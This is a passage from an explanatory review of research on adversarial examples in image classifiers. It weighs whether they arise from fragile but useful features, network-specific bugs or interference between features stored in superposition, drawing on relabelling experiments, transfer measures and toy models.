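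JS_Δ = JS(original, perturbed) / typical JS between the two classes.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The numerator compares the ensemble's outputs for an image before and after the attack. The denominator is the average distance between its outputs for clean images from the original class and its outputs for clean images from the class the attacker reached. A value near 1 means the perturbation changed the ensemble's outputs as much as replacing the image with a real member of the other class would. A value near 0 means the ensemble's outputs hardly changed, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network.

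Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets and with the fixed rule, and both checks support the measure. Ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, while examples made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. Nakkiran's attack strengthens the true class in the other networks, which under the fixed rule would help to teach a new network the wrong answer. The random-target result is useful because there is no consistent wrong answer to learn, yet accuracy was still close to chance.

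For the other check, they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. A pattern that the network learned under these alterations should survive them, but an accidental weak spot may not. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Of those made not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the true label.

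The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that have a JS_Δ below 0.10. These attacks are the most bug-like. A dash means that Crawford and colleagues list no figure for that budget. SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss both at the network's current weights and at the nearby weights where the loss is highest.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Ordinary training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
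|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, most successful attacks at 1/255 were bug-like, but almost none were at the usual budget of 8/255. The share depends on the cut-off, and at 1/255 it was only 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10. SVHN networks followed the same trend, as the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

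These shares exclude images on which the attack failed. The ordinary network was 94.1% accurate on clean images, 66.5% at 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255. Bug-like errors therefore affected roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255. They became more common at first, even as their share of successful attacks fell.

A perturbation with a low JS_Δ may still contain a useful feature. A small change may weaken a shared pattern enough to fool one network but not enough to shift the confident predictions of four others. Some of the bug-like examples at 1/255 could therefore contain features at low strength, like the smallest perturbations in the split-half MNIST experiment. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum. The examples that fail to transfer at 8/255 or 16/255 are better evidence for separate bugs, because the size of the perturbation cannot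 explain the failure.

The results for SAM also suggest that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses. In the examples Crawford and colleagues plotted, the loss rose steeply around bugs and much more gently around perturbations that changed features. Training with SAM reduced the share of bug-like attacks and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the features was 0.38 after either ordinary training or SAM, and 1.61 after adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove some bugs without making the features more robust, while adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack.

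Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the robust dataset. At 8/255, ordinary training on it gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues had concluded from a similar gap that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Bugs cannot explain most of the gap, because more than 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed features. When Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust dataset as the filter to produce another dataset, the new images looked like those of the non-robust dataset. They conclude that the network had learned non-robust features again, possibly because robust features are partly built from them. If so, filtering the data cannot fully separate the two kinds, and the robust-dataset experiment is weaker evidence than the relabelling experiment.

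### When the patterns help and when they mislead

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images, with a budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images did well above chance on all five. They scored 59.24% on nine types of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. Mouton and colleagues chose the target labels at random, so robust features may have contributed to some of these scores, as Goh found for CIFAR-10.

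They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on the original test images and on versions with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage:

| Images | Ordinary, original test | Adversarially trained, original test | Ordinary, damaged test | Adversarially trained, damaged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

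The ordinary networks did better than the adversarially trained ones on images like those in training, but much worse on damaged images. Adversarial training helped on damaged images in every collection except the chest X-rays. One would expect this if ordinary networks gain accuracy from fragile patterns that damage destroys. However, the damage was artificial, and adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses.

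Fragile patterns may also cause errors on unaltered images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet test images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 (4.28%). Zhang and colleagues propose that fine detail pointed the ordinary network to the wrong class on these 2,140 images. Filtering out the finest detail corrected 31.8% of its answers on them. The same filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images both networks had classified correctly.

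When Zhang and colleagues added the detail to other images, the network gave the original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so the detail's effect seems to depend on how it lines up with the rest of the picture.

The image selection makes the evidence weaker than it looks. The ordinary network was wrong on every image in the smaller group by definition, so any alteration could only raise its accuracy there. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group and 873 others in, which suggests that many were borderline cases. The filter corrected about 680 images, or 1.4% of the test set, and some of those may have changed by chance. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some images, so comparing such a pair would show how much of the effect is specific to non-robust features.

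### Patterns in the data and gaps in the data

The sparse-data argument attributes adversarial examples to directions in which the training images do not vary, so the data do not determine the network's answer there. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to directions in which the images vary slightly but informatively, so training places the boundary close to the images. If the sparse-data argument is right, more data would help to settle the boundary. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, more data would strengthen the evidence that the fragile pattern is worth using, as in the two-value example, where the best classifier for ordinary inputs is easy to fool.

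The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not separate these two causes. In the earlier sparse-data example, every value but the first is always zero. If we multiply these unused values by large weights and add them to the first, the resulting function still predicts every label correctly, but a tiny change to the input can reverse its prediction. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the unused values contain no information. Nakkiran objected on similar grounds that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, and that we therefore learn nothing about the data from the definition.

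The relabelling experiment does separate them. If an attacker changed only the unused values, a new network could learn to predict the new labels from those changes. On clean images those values would all be zero again, so the network would have to rely on the visible features, which point to the wrong class under the fixed rule. It would score close to zero, as the networks trained on Nakkiran's examples did, rather than the 43.7% measured in the experiment. Gaps in the data therefore cannot fully explain the perturbations that standard attacks find, but they could still produce the ones that do not transfer.

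Both causes can operate in the same network. Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as a natural consequence of their own account, because a network that has to ignore fragile patterns gets less information from each image. Kindermans and Staats' curve experiment points more towards gaps as the cause, since their noise-trained network did not need fragile patterns to be accurate. On photographs, the best-defended networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones, as one would expect if they give up some useful patterns.

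"Bug" covers any adversarial example that useful features don't explain, so the term doesn't identify a cause. In Nakkiran's black and white images, wrong labels produced the bugs. Other possible sources are leftover starting weights and interference between features that share the same neurons.

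## Features that share the same neurons

A layer of a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. This is called interference, and an attacker may be able to exploit it.

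### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features by arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow. If feature 1 has strength 1 and the others are absent, the sum is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly.

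If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and each reads as 0. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose 400 features share 80 neurons. If their directions all have length 1 and are spread evenly, the squared overlaps between one direction and all 400, including itself, add up to 400/80 = 5. The overlap with itself is 1, so the squared overlaps with the other 399 add up to 4, and a typical overlap is about 0.1 in size.

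To make a target feature look active without changing it, an attacker can change the strength of every other feature by 0.02, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering those that overlap negatively. Each change moves the target's reading by only 0.002, but together they raise it by 0.8. If the signs were random, the changes would typically move it by 0.04. A network can learn to subtract a small constant, such as 0.2, from every reading, which removes the random interference but not the attacker's.

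The whole change has an ℓ2 length of 0.4. Spending the same length on the target feature directly would raise its reading by only 0.4. The best attack does both, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change of length ε can move the reading by at most

ε√(k/m)

for k evenly spread features in m dimensions. Without superposition the limit is ε. With five features per dimension it is about 2.2ε.

### Toy models of superposition

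The link to adversarial examples comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper's model compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the model never represents more features than h has dimensions, because interference would add more reconstruction error than the extra features would remove. With the ReLU, it represents more features as they become sparser, at first by storing them in pairs that point in opposite directions.

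Each column of W has a length of about 1 if the model represents the corresponding feature and about 0 if it ignores it. The sum of the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues attacked the models with changes 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

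They point out that unlimited data need not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features. Here their account differs from the sparse-data argument. They hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. One of their four lines of evidence is a theoretical argument that superposition would explain many known facts. Perturbations would look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, and adversarial training would reduce accuracy because the network has to give up some features. Interference could also build up from layer to layer, since each layer passes its false readings to the next.

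Two more lines of evidence come from toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions:

- **From superposition to vulnerability.** Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying the chance that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. Models with more superposition were easier to fool. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation was about 0.99.
- **From robustness to superposition.** They then trained models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given level of sparsity, these models represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model.

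The toy experiments change superposition only indirectly, by making features sparser. This also changes the inputs that the attacker starts from, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make sparse models look safer. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

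### Predicting the attack and its transfer

A toy classifier allows a more precise test because researchers can calculate the best attack and compare it with the one a search finds. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave a network evidence for k classes. The network had to pass the evidence through m dimensions and identify the class with the most. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after any change to the evidence, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

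The best input change for moving this network from class j to class k is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), where Wₑ compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. Each piece of evidence changes in proportion to its overlap with the difference between those directions. The perturbations found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

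When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The classes no longer interfered with each other, so any change to the input that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

The same experiments suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The networks learned almost identical arrangements when Stevinson and colleagues made neighbouring classes tend to appear together, and 98% of attacks transferred. If correlations between natural features constrain image networks similarly, superposition could explain why perturbations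 transferred in the split-half MNIST experiment.

### Evidence from image networks

Superposition is plausible in image networks. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers. But nobody has a list of the true features in its hidden layers, so researchers have to estimate how many there are and how much they overlap.

For their fourth line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and others adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's outputs from a large set of learned features, using only a few at a time. With 8, 16 or 32 features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly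 in a real network, so this is evidence only that adversarial training reduces superposition, not that reducing superposition makes a network more robust.

A robust network that used fewer features for each image would also get a better reconstruction score, even if its superposition had not changed. They did not think of this possibility. Suppose a layer has 512 features, each with its own neuron, and 100 of them are active at once. An autoencoder limited to 32 features at a time would reconstruct this layer badly, although no two features share a neuron.

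Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activate more features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the autoencoder used an average of 126 features for clean images and 351 for images attacked with repeated gradient steps. This increase would be expected if the attack exploits interference, but an attack that strongly activates the wrong class could also activate many of that class's own features.

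Stevinson and colleagues looked for interference in the final layer, where the class directions are known. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the ten CIFAR-10 scores. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The last column of the table shows how well the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects:

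| Dimensions before the ten scores | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Some of this pattern is unavoidable when only two numbers determine ten scores, because almost any change that turns a truck into a car also moves the other scores. The correlation also describes the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. When each class could have its own dimension, overlap explained little of the attack's side effects.

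Stevinson and colleagues found a similar effect without a narrow layer. When they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create weaknesses. If the weaknesses came from leftover starting weights, we would expect the opposite, because weight decay shrinks those weights.

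### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly a layer's activity is divided among the learned features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

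F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, it had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values.

The effect of adversarial training depended on task difficulty and network size. F often fell, by as much as 60%, in small networks or on ten-class problems, and often rose in wide networks or on two-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose to as much as four times its original value in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

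This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found a reduction in the same type of network, since ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10. The two groups also measured different things. F can rise simply because activity is spread more evenly, and a rise in F implies superposition only once F exceeds the number of neurons. Results from sparse autoencoders also depend on how many features the autoencoder can learn and how strongly its training favours sparsity. The CIFAR-10 result is still evidence against a simple rule that robust networks have less superposition.

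### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. To test this, he returned to the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions and made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

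The design makes this result likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could have, so an attacker could easily overwrite any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature also did very little harm to the model's performance. The model had to reconstruct its inputs instead of predicting a label, so "non-robust" does not mean quite what it did for Ilyas and colleagues.

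If Elimadi is right, the experiments in which adversarial training reduced superposition are weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. The network could become robust because it stops using fragile features, and the fall in superposition could be a side effect. Adversarial training also flattens the decision boundary and moves it away from the data, and these changes could protect the network instead of the fall in superposition.

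### Separating interference from fragile patterns

Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because linear classifiers have them too. The earlier classifier that took the sign of x₁ + 40x₂ had only two features, each with its own dimension, yet an attacker could fool it on nearly every input. Combining all the inputs into one score does not count as superposition, because superposition requires that the network can still approximately recover the separate features, and nobody can recover 784 pixel values from one score. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

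The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is also hard to explain by interference alone. If an attacker made a network classify a cat as "deer" purely by adding small amounts of unrelated features, a new network trained on such images would learn that those features mean "deer", which would not help it recognise real deer. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. That is possible, because the most efficient attack also strengthens the target feature. In the example with 400 features, this direct part makes up a fifth of the attack's squared length. But the new network would then learn about deer from the predictive part of the perturbation, not from the interference.

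The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a network stores the same features differently. Stevinson and colleagues expect a feature to be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that determine the answer, and fragile if it interferes with them. Under the other explanation, the weakness lies in the pattern itself, so a small change to the image can reverse the pattern however the network stores it.

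An experiment with artificial images made from known patterns could test whether adversarial examples come mainly from interference between overlapping features or from fragile patterns in the data. One dataset would contain only patterns too strong for the attacker to reverse within the budget. Another would add weak patterns that help to predict the label but that the attacker can reverse. Researchers would train networks of the same width on both datasets, penalising overlap between features in only some of them, and compare networks with similar accuracy on clean images. If interference is the main cause, networks with overlapping features should be easy to fool even on the dataset with only strong patterns, and penalising overlap should protect them on both. If fragile patterns are the main cause, penalising overlap should help little, and removing the weak patterns should make networks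 robust with or without the penalty.

The same test is harder on photographs, where nobody knows the true features. Bereska and colleagues suggest limiting superposition through the network's design, for example with a different activation function, and then measuring robustness. The design change could affect the decision boundary in other ways, so the comparison would need a control network with the same change but no reduction in superposition.
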